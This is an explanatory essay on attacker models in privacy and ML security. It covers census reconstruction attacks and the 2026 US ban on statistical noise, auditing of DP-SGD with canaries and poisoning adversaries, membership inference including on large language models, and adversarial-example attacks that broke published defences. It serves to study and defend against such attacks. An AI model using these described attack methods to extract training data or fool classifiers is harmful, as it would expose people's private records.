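Part of the dispute is about the baseline. The guessers use the block's racial make-up, which comes from the census tables, so Abowd and colleagues think their comparison probably understates the harm. But neither the guessers nor the attacker used people's names, which can indicate race and ethnicity. The study also ignored the estimates of race that some vendors sold. A guesser with this information should do better than 2.5% or 20% for people who differ from their neighbours, though the study doesn't measure how much better.

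Another question is whose risk counts. The most exposed group has 3.36 million people, or 1.2% of the 276.0 million in the best file. The attacker attempted 2.42 million of them and was right about 2.30 million, which is 95% of its attempts and 68% of the group. The paper's abstract gives the impression that the 95% applies to the whole group. Swapping had removed the matching records for the people the attacker did not attempt. The attack was also right more than half the time for a wider group of 23.8 million people, who live in blocks of fewer than 100 residents and differ from their block's most common answer. Title 13 protects each person's answers, so a low average risk is a weak defence of the 2010 tables.

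The critics have a better case on unconfirmed matches, at least when the attacker buys a list and matches names in bulk. The 95.4% for commercial data covers only people whom the vendors had placed in the right block, and Abowd and colleagues needed the confidential file to identify them, so a buyer of the list could not. But a landlord, a former partner or a government agency may already know where the target lives. For these cases, an attacker with the best file is the better model, and most people who are 95% sure of a match would act on it without confirming it.

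Such an attacker will often know the target's race already, so the harm in the experiment may be small. Abowd and colleagues chose race and ethnicity as an illustration, and they suggest that a larger attack could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or a household with more people than its lease allows. Those disclosures would be more serious, but they depend on household tables that the study did not reconstruct.

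### The 2020 system and its cost

The Bureau's 2020 system adds random noise to the statistics and derives both tables and individual records from the result. Abowd and colleagues ran it on the 2010 data and compared it with two levels of swapping.

| Protection applied to the 2010 answers | Rebuilt records that match a real resident, out of 308.7 million | Correct for the most exposed people, with the best data |
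|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 2.30 of 2.42 million (95.2%) |
| Swapping 5% of housing units | 91.1% | 3.11 of 3.19 million (97.4%) |
| Swapping 50% of housing units | 62.6% | 1.57 of 2.01 million (77.9%) |
| The 2020 system | 36.6% | 147,000 of 671,000 (21.8%) |

Under the 2020 system, the attacker attempted far fewer matches and did about as well as the proportional guesser. Swapping half of all housing units gave much weaker protection and produced statistics that were mostly far less accurate. The suppression rules from the 1980 census, which withhold small counts, would have removed up to 87.7% of the block-level tables that states use to draw voting districts.

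The same experiment shows how much the noise reduced accuracy. In the swapped file from 2010, 96.4% of records matched a real resident of the block on sex, age group, race and ethnicity, compared with 36.7% in the file from the 2020 system. The 2020 system's match rate was 77.0% in blocks with at least 1,000 residents and 8.0% in blocks with fewer than ten. This is a harsh measure, since a record fails if noise moves it by one age group or into the next block, and such errors partly cancel when users add blocks together. Abowd and colleagues report that the system met the Bureau's accuracy targets for redistricting, but the detailed data for a single small block are mostly noise.

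The experiment tests only one attack. Differential privacy bounds the success of every attack, but at the Bureau's settings even Kulynych and colleagues' tighter bound allows a large rise in an attacker's success. Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, writes that the Bureau chose its settings to keep the data as useful as possible at an acceptable level of protection, and gave less weight to provable guarantees. According to Desfontaines, the switch from swapping to differential privacy angered demographers partly because the errors became impossible to ignore. Swapping had also introduced errors, but less openly.

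### The 2026 ban on noise

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) took effect. The order covers statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles figures such as those on foreign investment. It makes accurate and objective information the primary goal and forbids adding noise to any statistical product. The preferred method is coarsening, which means rounding numbers or grouping people and places. The agencies may withhold figures only as a last resort. The order does not override any other law, so the duty of confidentiality remains.

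The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) explains that noise had raised concerns that the statistics were less accurate and trustworthy. George Cook, the Bureau's acting director, described the order as a blunt statement that the Bureau will publish "more or less what it's collected". Brookings' *What's the noise?* reports that supporters also consider the older methods easier to understand. Users can see that a figure is missing or an age range is wide, and allow for it.

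The Census Bureau interprets the ban as covering swapping and synthetic data too, so it cannot simply go back to its 2010 methods. Johnson and Bowen write in *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* that the order moves the Bureau closer to its 1980 census standards, which it has called insufficient.

Whether rounding is more accurate than noise depends on how much of each the publisher uses. Rounding a count to the nearest 5 gives an average error of 1.2, while Laplace noise with ε = 1 gives an average error of 1. The rounding error never exceeds 2, whereas the noise exceeds 2 about 14% of the time. But rounding gives no protection against an attacker who knows everyone else's record. A count of 12 becomes 10 and a count of 13 becomes 15, so an attacker who knows of 12 cases and sees 15 knows that the remaining person is the thirteenth. This comparison is for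 a single count, but the census publishes billions, and their ε values add up, so each count needs much more noise for the same total protection.

Coarsening can also remove a lot of detail before it hides anyone. The man aged 67–69 in the Alabama block is the only White man there, so wider age groups would not hide him. To hide him, the Bureau would have to stop publishing race by sex for the block or merge the block with others.

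Critics therefore expect the order to reduce privacy, detail or both. In *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026), the Association of Public Data Users (APDU) argues that the order doesn't guarantee more accurate data and that rural areas, tribal areas and neighbourhoods will lose the most. Kansas, for example, has 33 counties with fewer than 4,000 people, and even county figures may be difficult to publish there. APDU adds that some critics of the 2020 system also oppose the ban. Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether the department had enough technical evidence and consulted enough experts.

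The order leaves the assumed attacker unchanged. At a statisticians' conference in Boston on 2 August, Bureau officials said that their interpretation of the confidentiality law had not changed and that reconstruction and re-identification remained unacceptable. Hart (2026) reports this in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* and says one open question is how the Bureau will assess risk without the formal accounting that differential privacy provided. Hart also argues that the Bureau had long presented the choice of ε as technical when it was a policy decision about acceptable risk. That criticism is fair and applies equally to deciding how coarse a table must be.

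### Lost data and the order's status

Accounts of the Boston session differ on how much data will disappear. Hart writes that officials said they were not discontinuing any statistical product because of the order. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports, citing audience members' notes, that officials confirmed they would withdraw entire data sets. Both accounts could be true if a product continues with fewer tables. Michael Hawes, a co-author of the attack study who chaired the session, said, "There will be consequences. That's unavoidable." Some experts and advocacy groups suspect that the policy has political aims, which the officials denied.

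On 4 August the Bureau postponed the one-year results of the American Community Survey, its main annual source on income, housing and education, without giving a new date. In a letter to the commerce secretary, The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, called the delay a direct result of the order. The Bureau published the results on 29 October, and Census State Data Centers (2026) describe them as the survey's first release under the new policy. These results are a poor test of what happens to small places, because the standard tables cover only areas with at least 65,000 people and the supplementary tables only those with at least 20,000 (Census Bureau, 2026). On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release the five-year results in January 2027.

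The order was still in force in early December 2026. The BEA applied it within a week, in a release on foreign investment. The Census Bureau is moving more slowly and expects the American Community Survey to comply fully by 2029. One set of employment statistics will keep its noise for now because agreements with about a dozen states require it. For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish trial tables in mid-2027 and ask for comments. Those tables may no longer include race, because the administration proposed in September to drop the questions on race and ethnicity, as Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census* reports. The Congress that takes office in January could oppose the changes to the census.

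## Private training of machine-learning models

The weights of a trained model, like the figures in a census table, are statistics computed from people's records. A hospital that releases a model trained on patient files may reveal whose files it used. The usual protection is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), a training method with a proved upper limit on ε. Attacks on models trained this way usually extract far less information than the limit allows, and practitioners rely on this. Swanberg and colleagues quote an "undocumented but still widely used goal" of keeping ε at 10 or below, although at ε = 10 the guarantee permits almost error-free membership inference.

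### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training repeats one step many times. The trainer takes a batch of records and measures the model's error on each, called the loss. For every record, the trainer computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and then moves the weights the opposite way. Nothing limits the length of a gradient, so one unusual record can leave a visible mark on the model. DP-SGD changes the step as follows:

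1. Pick a random batch and compute each record's gradient separately.
2. Shorten ("clip") any gradient longer than a chosen length C to exactly C. With C = 1, a gradient of length 20 shrinks to 1, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by the batch size and move the weights.
5. Add the privacy cost of the step to a running total.

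After clipping, one record can change the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C can hide that record's effect, much as Laplace noise hides one patient's effect on a count.

The total privacy loss is hard to bound because training may take thousands of steps. *Adversary Instantiation* (Nasr, Song and colleagues, 2021) reports that naive accounting gives an ε far above 10,000 for accurate networks. In 2016, Martín Abadi and colleagues published a better accounting method, which gave proven values below 10 for the same algorithm. Others then improved the proof further, so the proven privacy guarantee for a model could improve after it had been trained.

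### What the proof gives the attacker

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, describe the attacker assumed in the standard proof. It sees the noisy update after every step and knows the batch size and the sum of everyone else's clipped gradients. It multiplies the update by the batch size and subtracts that sum, which leaves noise, plus the target's clipped gradient if the target's record was in the batch. In units of the clipping threshold C, the attacker has to distinguish noise centred on 0 from noise whose centre is at most 1 away.

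The proof also assumes the attacker can choose the other records, the starting weights, the training settings and the gradient it inserts. Nasr and colleagues point out that the definition of differential privacy requires some of these powers, because it has to hold for every dataset. Others, mainly access to the intermediate models, are assumed only because nobody knows how to prove a better bound for deep networks without them. The proof treats the result of every training step as published and adds up the privacy losses, whereas most companies release only the final model. The assumption is realistic in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own data, see the intermediate models and can submit any gradient.

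### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

A proof gives an upper bound on ε. An audit gives a lower bound by playing the attacker. The auditor trains many models, some with a chosen extra record (a "canary") and some without, and an attack guesses which are which. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of models with the canary that it identifies, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the others that it wrongly accuses. The definition of differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so

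ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, with a proved ε of 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the attack had a TPR of 1.7% and an FPR of 0.2%. If these rates are exact, the formula gives ln(8.5), or about 2.1. But they come from 1,000 trials with only two false positives. At 95% confidence, the true TPR could be as low as 0.99% and the true FPR as high as 0.72%, which lowers the bound to about 0.3. Nasr and colleagues report 0.31.

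The number of trials also limits how large an ε an audit can demonstrate. An attack that guessed right in all 1,000 trials would show only that ε is at least 5.60, so an audit of this size cannot confirm a proved value of 10. Each trial normally requires training a model, and this one type of attack took 3,000 GPU-hours.

A lower bound above the proved value means the code or the proof is wrong. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes an audit that needs only two training runs if the attacker sees every update. The audit found bugs that earlier audits had missed.

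### Six adversaries

Nasr and colleagues built six attackers, each more powerful than the one before, and used the datasets MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and Purchase (shopping records).

| Adversary | What it can do | Lower bound on ε | Proved ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Query the final model about a record drawn at random | 0.31 (CIFAR-10) | 4 |
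| Static poisoning | Also design the extra record | Higher than with query access on all three datasets | 1 to 10 |
| Intermediate models | Also see the model after every step | 0.25 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Adaptive poisoning | Also redesign the extra record during training | 0.37 (Purchase) | 2 |
| Gradient attack | Insert a gradient of its choice directly | 0.3 | 1 |
| Chosen dataset | Also design all the other records | 3.6 | 4 |

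The rows are not directly comparable because the examples come from different datasets and settings. The paper calls the gradient attack "almost tight" at ε = 1, which overstates a result of 0.3.

The last attacker almost reaches the proved limit. It builds a dataset that the untrained model already labels perfectly, so the other records have gradients of zero. It also sets the learning rate to zero, so the noise never moves the weights. Only the noise that DP-SGD adds then obscures the planted gradient. The proof covers this setup, although nobody would train a useful model this way. Nasr and colleagues conclude that better accounting can no longer lower ε for this adversary. Any further improvement has to come from a different algorithm or a weaker adversary.

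Seeing the intermediate models helped the attacker surprisingly little, even though this is the assumption people most often call unrealistic. Control over gradients helped more, so Nasr and colleagues suggested that theorists try restricting the attacker to inserting records. They thought better attacks were unlikely to close the gap entirely.

### Audits that see only the final model

Three years later, better attacks had closed a good part of the gap. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) used an attacker that sees only the final model and inserts one ordinary training example, but chooses the starting weights. They got these weights by training the model without privacy on similar data. The model therefore already fitted the ordinary records, so their gradients were small and the target's stood out. Choosing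 the weights this way has much the same effect as choosing the dataset, but the data is natural and the model still learns something.

| Audit at a proved ε of 10 | Ordinary starting weights | Worst-case starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, whole model | 3.41 | 6.48 |
| CIFAR-10, whole model | 0.69 | 4.96 |
| CIFAR-10, last layer only | 7.69 | 8.30 |

The last row is the closest to common practice, in which a company fine-tunes a model trained on public data using its private data. An outsider may know the starting weights, and whoever supplied the public model could have chosen them. Even with ordinary weights, this audit reached three quarters of the proved value.

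These figures are somewhat too high. An attack gives each model a score, and the auditor picks a cut-off above which the attack's guess is "in". Many auditors tried several cut-offs on the same scores and reported the best result, although some cut-offs look good only by luck. Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, simulated this practice with a known privacy level. Bounds that should have been too high at most 5% of the time were too high up to 19.4% of the time.

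Dorseuil and colleagues then repeated several published audits with valid methods. For last-layer training at a proved ε of 10, the bound fell from 9.14 with the old method to 8.06 with the best valid one. At a proved ε of 1, it fell from 0.63 to 0.16. In a separate audit by Cebere and colleagues, where the attacker inserts gradients but sees only the starting and final models, the bound fell from 7.11 to 6.60 at a proved ε of 8. The bounds fell further in the 2023 audit, where the attacker sees every update. For proved ε of 4 and above, they dropped from 78% to 88% of the proved value to between 46% and 75%. Part of the drop occurs because the valid methods are conservative. The final-model results at large ε remain high after the correction.

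Auditing is also becoming more efficient. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) presents a method that plants many canaries in a single training run and gets tighter bounds from 100 canaries than rival methods get from nearly 2,500, but it requires access to the internals of the training process. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025) concluded that audits of realistic DP-SGD were still not both efficient and tight, even with strong access.

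### Proofs for hidden steps

Theorists have also tried to narrow this gap by lowering the upper bound on privacy loss. The standard bound grows without limit as training continues, because every step adds to the total. *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares* (2025) explains that the privacy loss may level off if the intermediate models stay hidden. Roughly, this is because the noise from later steps also obscures what the model learned from a record earlier.

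The first proofs of this kind required a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Deep networks do not have such a loss. Later proofs needed only convexity. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) credits Chien and Li with relaxing the convexity and smoothness requirements in 2025. These proofs don't conflict with the high audit results, because a bound that levels off improves on the standard bound only once training has lasted long enough.

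### What the worst case costs

Ertan and van Dijk ask how little noise a trainer can add without giving up on the worst-case attacker. Suppose one pass through the shuffled data takes M updates. They prove that either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or the attacker's advantage, its TPR minus its FPR, can reach at least

½ · (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, M is 390. The noise must then be at least 0.29, or the advantage can reach 0.44 after a single pass. This minimum falls slowly as the dataset grows, because it depends on the logarithm of M. With 5.8 billion image-text pairs and batches of 256, it is still about 0.17.

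At the floor, the trainer gets neither privacy nor accuracy. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.2% to 43.4% after 25 passes, and ε was at least 19.5 after the first pass and 219 after the last.

The theorem is sound, but the accuracy figures make private training look worse than it is because Ertan and van Dijk tuned most of the settings for training without noise. Just raising the batch size to 512 increased accuracy to 61.9%, since a larger batch spreads the same noise over more records. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites work that reached more than 80% on CIFAR-10 with ε ≈ 8, which takes more noise than the floor. At ε ≈ 1, however, the best result it cites is 60%, against more than 99% without privacy. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed adversary, who sees every noisy update, rather than to DP-SGD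 itself.

### When the proof describes a different algorithm

Even when a proof assumes an adversary this powerful, real leakage is guaranteed to stay below the proved ε only if the proof describes the computation that the software performs. According to Ertan and van Dijk, most implementations shuffle the data and split it into batches but report an ε calculated for batches drawn independently at random. Earlier research had found that shuffling gives weaker provable privacy.

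Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, found another mismatch in step 4, the division by the batch size. The usual proof covers the noisy sum but not the division. If the divisor depends on the number of records, one extra record slightly shrinks the noise. Suppose a model has a million weights and trains on all its records at once. With 1,001 records instead of 1,000, the variance of the noise is 0.2% smaller. An attacker who knows everyone else's gradients can estimate that variance from the million coordinates with a standard error of about 0.14%, which gives useful evidence about whether the extra record is there. Dividing by a fixed number would remove that evidence.

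Wang and colleagues audited single training steps of four published methods, three of which used Meta's popular Opacus library, and measured more leakage than the usual proof allows. They had to use small datasets, where the effect is largest. The usual proof assumes an attacker who already knows almost everything but sees the wrong output, just as the chosen-ciphertext game left out when decryption failed.

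### Three explanations for the gap

When an attack reaches 0.69 and the proven bound is 10, the proof may be loose, the attack may be weak, or the proof may assume powers that no real attacker has, and more than one of these can be true.

Researchers learn that an attack was weak when someone finds a better one with the same access, and that a proof was loose when someone proves a lower ε for the same adversary. They can test whether a particular power matters by removing it, keeping the dataset, the proved ε and the number of trials fixed, and measuring how much weaker the best attack becomes. Nasr and colleagues built their hierarchy for this purpose, but the figures in the table do not allow a clean comparison. Annamalai and De Cristofaro provide a cleaner one, in which the choice of starting weights alone accounts for the difference between 0.69 and 4.96 on CIFAR-10.

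The chosen-dataset attack leaves little room for a better proof against the full worst-case adversary. For an attacker who sees only the final model of a long training run, some of the gap is probably slack in the proof, since hidden-step proofs have removed such slack in simpler settings. The low figures from 2021 were also partly due to weak attacks. The rest of the gap depends largely on who the attacker is, which the trainer can partly control. Modi and colleagues note that a company can compute its own gradients and keep its intermediate models private, which makes the weaker adversary the right one as long as nobody steals those models.

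Modi and colleagues also show that a low audit result proves little by itself, since an audited ε is only a lower bound and the true value could be anywhere between it and the proved ε. They add a filter to DP-SGD that drops records that look out of place during training. It scores each record using only the privately trained model, so the proved ε stays the same. Against attackers who see only the final model and plant ordinary inputs, the audited ε fell to almost 0 with little loss of accuracy. The filter may make training more private, or it may just remove the odd or mislabelled images that auditors use as canaries. It still lowered the audited ε when they designed canaries to get past it, but they accept that the audits may be missing some privacy loss.

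### When an average hides the leak

Some developers give up on proofs and use defences tested only against known membership-inference attacks. For years, the usual test was the attack's average accuracy on an equal mix of training records and records not used in training. This test assumes too weak an adversary, because an attack must do well across the whole mix to score highly.

Suppose 10,000 people have records in the training data and another 10,000 do not. An attack that labels 60% of the first group and 40% of the second as "in" has an accuracy of 60%, but 40% of its "in" labels are wrong. An attack that labels only 100 people as "in", all correctly, has an accuracy of just 50.5%, yet it exposes those 100 people with certainty. Nasr and colleagues' query attack was closer to the second kind. Its average accuracy was 50.75%, but when a record was equally likely to be in or out of the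 training data, about nine in ten of its "in" labels were correct.

In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should instead report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. In the example, the second attack scores at least 1%. The first scores about 0.15% if only its yes-or-no answers are available, and guessing scores 0.1%. Most earlier attacks did poorly on the new measure.

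Carlini and colleagues' own attack, LiRA, identified about ten times as many members at low false-positive rates. For each record, it compares the model under attack with many reference models, some trained with the record and some without, to see which group the model resembles more. A low loss on a strange photograph is good evidence that the model trained on it, whereas any decent model would have a low loss on an easy one.

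The new measure still averages over everyone in the training data. If only ten of the 10,000 people were completely exposed, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% would be about 0.2%, which looks harmless. The census dispute was also about this difference between the average person and the most exposed.

In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr re-examined five defences that had no privacy proof, using stronger attacks and measuring the leakage of the most vulnerable records. The original evaluations had underestimated the leakage by a factor of about ten. None of the five protected these records as well as a well-tuned version of DP-SGD with similar accuracy, even though its ε was so large that its guarantee was meaningless.

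This last result partly supports the practitioners who rely on the gap. DP-SGD with very little noise can protect people better than its proof guarantees, and better than defences designed around particular attacks, but the evidence again comes only from testing a set of attacks.

### Membership tests on large language models

LiRA needs many reference models, so using it on large language models takes a great deal of compute. Researchers mostly tried attacks that need less. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Michael Duan and colleagues reported in 2024 that such attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to the models seeing a huge amount of text only a few times, and to passages outside the training data often overlapping with passages inside it, which blurs the line between members and non-members.

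Some of the more successful results overstated how well the attacks worked. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), Debeshee Das, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr examined eight published test sets. The members and non-members came from different sources or periods, so a classifier could often separate them by clues such as dates. Classifiers that made no use of the language model did better than the best attacks.

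In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues ran the strong test, LiRA, using reference models of up to a billion parameters trained on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. It worked, so earlier attacks had failed partly because they were weak. But in practical settings its AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, stayed below 0.7, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Many individual verdicts also depended so heavily on the randomness of training that they were no better than chance. Because AUC averages over all the text, a low value does not rule out that a model has memorised a few passages, such as a password, word for word.

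## Inputs altered to fool classifiers

Some attackers want a model to make a mistake, whereas a membership-inference attacker only extracts information from it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues use the usual broad definition of an adversarial example, any input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Most research concerns a narrower kind, like those Christian Szegedy and colleagues made in 2013. They took images that a leading classifier labelled correctly and changed the pixels so slightly that people typically saw no difference, but the classifier gave the altered images different labels.

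Based on this discovery, researchers defined a standard adversary, who knows the model's weights but may change each input only slightly. For several years, most defences failed even against this adversary, because their designers had tested them with attacks that were too weak. Critics argued that the adversary was unrealistic, since real attackers rarely know the weights and have no reason to keep their changes small.

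### The small-change attacker

Let L(x, y) be a classifier's loss on an input x whose true label is y. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low. The standard robustness objective first lets the attacker add the most harmful change δ of size at most r, and then takes the average:

E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ r ].

The size ‖δ‖ is often defined as the largest change to any single number in the input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, and a common choice of r lets the attacker change each number by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

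A white-box attacker usually looks for δ with projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from a random point within distance r of the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, rather than the weights, as in training. The attacker then changes the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the altered image back within r of the original if it has gone further, and repeats these steps, sometimes thousands of times.

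A simple classifier shows why the gradient helps so much. Suppose it adds some of the 3,072 numbers, subtracts the others, and gives the right label as long as the total is above zero. For a certain photograph, the total is 300r. An attacker who knows which numbers are added and which are subtracted can move each one by a tenth of r in the harmful direction, which lowers the total by about 307r and changes the label. If an attacker instead moves every number by the full r, up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel out. The total then typically shifts by √3,072 · r, or about 55r, and the chance of lowering it by at least 300r is about three in 100 million.

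The small-change attacker had practical advantages for research. Two teams that use the same images and the same r can compare results directly. Nobody has to relabel the altered images, because a small enough change should never turn a cat into a dog. Gilmer and colleagues report that Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy intended this attacker as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other problems. Resisting small changes is also necessary for any broader kind of robustness, since an attacker who may change an image in any way can choose a small change.

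### Defences that hid the gradient

An attack that follows gradients fails if the gradients are useless, even if the classifier is no harder to fool. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on this effect. The paper's attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set on the attacker.

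One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the colour usually leaves the row as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The designers reported 50% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues ran the network forwards as normal, but treated the encoding as a smooth function of similar shape when computing the gradient. Attacks using these approximate gradients reduced accuracy to 0%.

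Another defence resized each image at random and added random padding before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random choice was of little use for the next. The designers had considered an attack that covered many more random choices but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random samples of the resizing and padding, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

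A third way to lose the gradient is to run the input through so many steps of computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. PixelDefend did this by using a generative model to clean up each image. Its accuracy fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

These failures left signs in the original results. If a defence does better against a white-box attack than against a black-box one, the white-box attack was badly built. Thermometer encoding combined with extra training had 80% accuracy against its designers' white-box attack but only 67% against images made to fool a different model. Athalye and colleagues list other warning signs: random search finds failures that the gradient attack misses, a larger r doesn't help the attacker, or an attack with no limit on size still sometimes fails.

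The way researchers summarised several attacks could also hide a failure. Suppose one attack fools a classifier on half the test images and another fools it on the other half. A table that lists the attacks separately shows 50% accuracy for each, but an attacker who tries both on every image always succeeds. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the best attack for each image before averaging.

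The two defences that did not hide gradients both used adversarial training, which generates altered images during training and teaches the model to label them correctly. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either defence below what its designers had claimed. The better known of the two, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images, far below the 95% that an ordinary model achieves on unaltered ones.

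### Adaptive tests that were still too weak

Athalye and colleagues concluded that every proposed defence should be tested with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed after the defence is final and with full knowledge of it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, most of which had passed an adaptive test, and got past all of them.

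| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

The first two rows come from Athalye and colleagues and the others from Tramèr and colleagues, all on CIFAR-10 with the same r. Some of these defences made the model less robust. On the network that ME-Net used, adversarial training alone keeps more than 40% accuracy, but adversarial training combined with ME-Net kept 32%, probably because the designers had trained the model against their own weak attack.

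Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to break the defences. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that had broken some earlier defence, without asking what would break their own. One defence, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the loss jump with tiny changes to the image. Its designers tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with images made to fool a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps.

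Other designers gave the attacker the wrong goal. One defence flagged an image as altered if adding noise changed the classifier's scores in an unusual way, and its designers claimed it detected 71% of attacks. The usual attacks push the classifier towards extreme confidence or stop right at the boundary between two labels, and both look unusual. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered images so that their scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. An improved version of this attack always fooled the classifier, and the defence detected none of the altered images, though it still flagged some ordinary images by mistake.

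The simplest attack on a defence built on random sampling was to submit the same unaltered image repeatedly. The defence mislabelled such an image 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, fifty attempts succeed at least once with 92% probability.

A reported accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, just as an audit gives only a lower limit on ε. Finding the true worst case is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Some defences come with a proof of robustness, but *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes these as often impractical because they need so much computation.

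### An attacker with too little freedom

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing case. Someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally has to get past software that recognises the video, but the viewers want to watch the match and will put up with cropping or a large border. A spammer can write a message from scratch instead of subtly altering an existing one. Researchers often motivated their work with a stop sign altered to confuse self-driving cars, but an attacker can put a bag over the sign or knock it over. That takes no expertise and works every time, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

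Distance is also a poor measure of how visible a change is. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely noticeable but changes most of its pixel values a lot. Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry's defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. When they altered the background and left the digit readable, the defence failed on every image. When they drew random lines across the image, they needed a median of six attempts to cause an error, and no access to the model.

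An attacker who can choose among ordinary inputs may not have to alter anything. The attacker can submit normal images until the classifier makes a mistake, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on normal images. Fenaux and colleagues compared published CIFAR-10 models and found an average error rate of 6.0% for undefended models and 12.3% for defended ones, so the defences roughly doubled this attacker's success rate.

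Whether a defence is worthwhile then depends on how often attackers turn up, which calls for a prior over types of attacker. Take one of the stronger attacks in the same study, called VNI-FGSM. It fooled undefended models on 85.6% of images and defended ones on 29.5%. If a share p of inputs comes from this attacker and the rest are normal, the defence reduces total errors when

p × (85.6 − 29.5) > (1 − p) × (12.3 − 6.0),

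that is, when p is above about 10%. Gilmer and colleagues cite a similar calculation for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. A company that minds a successful attack much more than an ordinary mistake would accept a lower threshold.

Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. The other authors held that more errors among the inputs an attacker may submit should only make a classifier easier to attack. Goodfellow replied that the number of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against many models. The simple classifier above supports his reply, because random changes almost never fool it but anyone who knows its weights can fool it immediately.

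### An attacker with too much knowledge

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied attackers in practice in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A security company's phishing detector, which compared screenshots of web pages with known brands, marked 9,174 pages as uncertain in July 2022. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the software. The phishers had restyled company names (25 pages), blurred logos (23), cropped logos (20), or left out the company name (16), none of which requires computing gradients.

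The sample contains only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would miss a good gradient attack, which would make the detector confidently wrong and keep the page from reaching the analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues also admit that they cannot prove how anyone made a given page. Their study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but it does little to show that nobody uses gradients.

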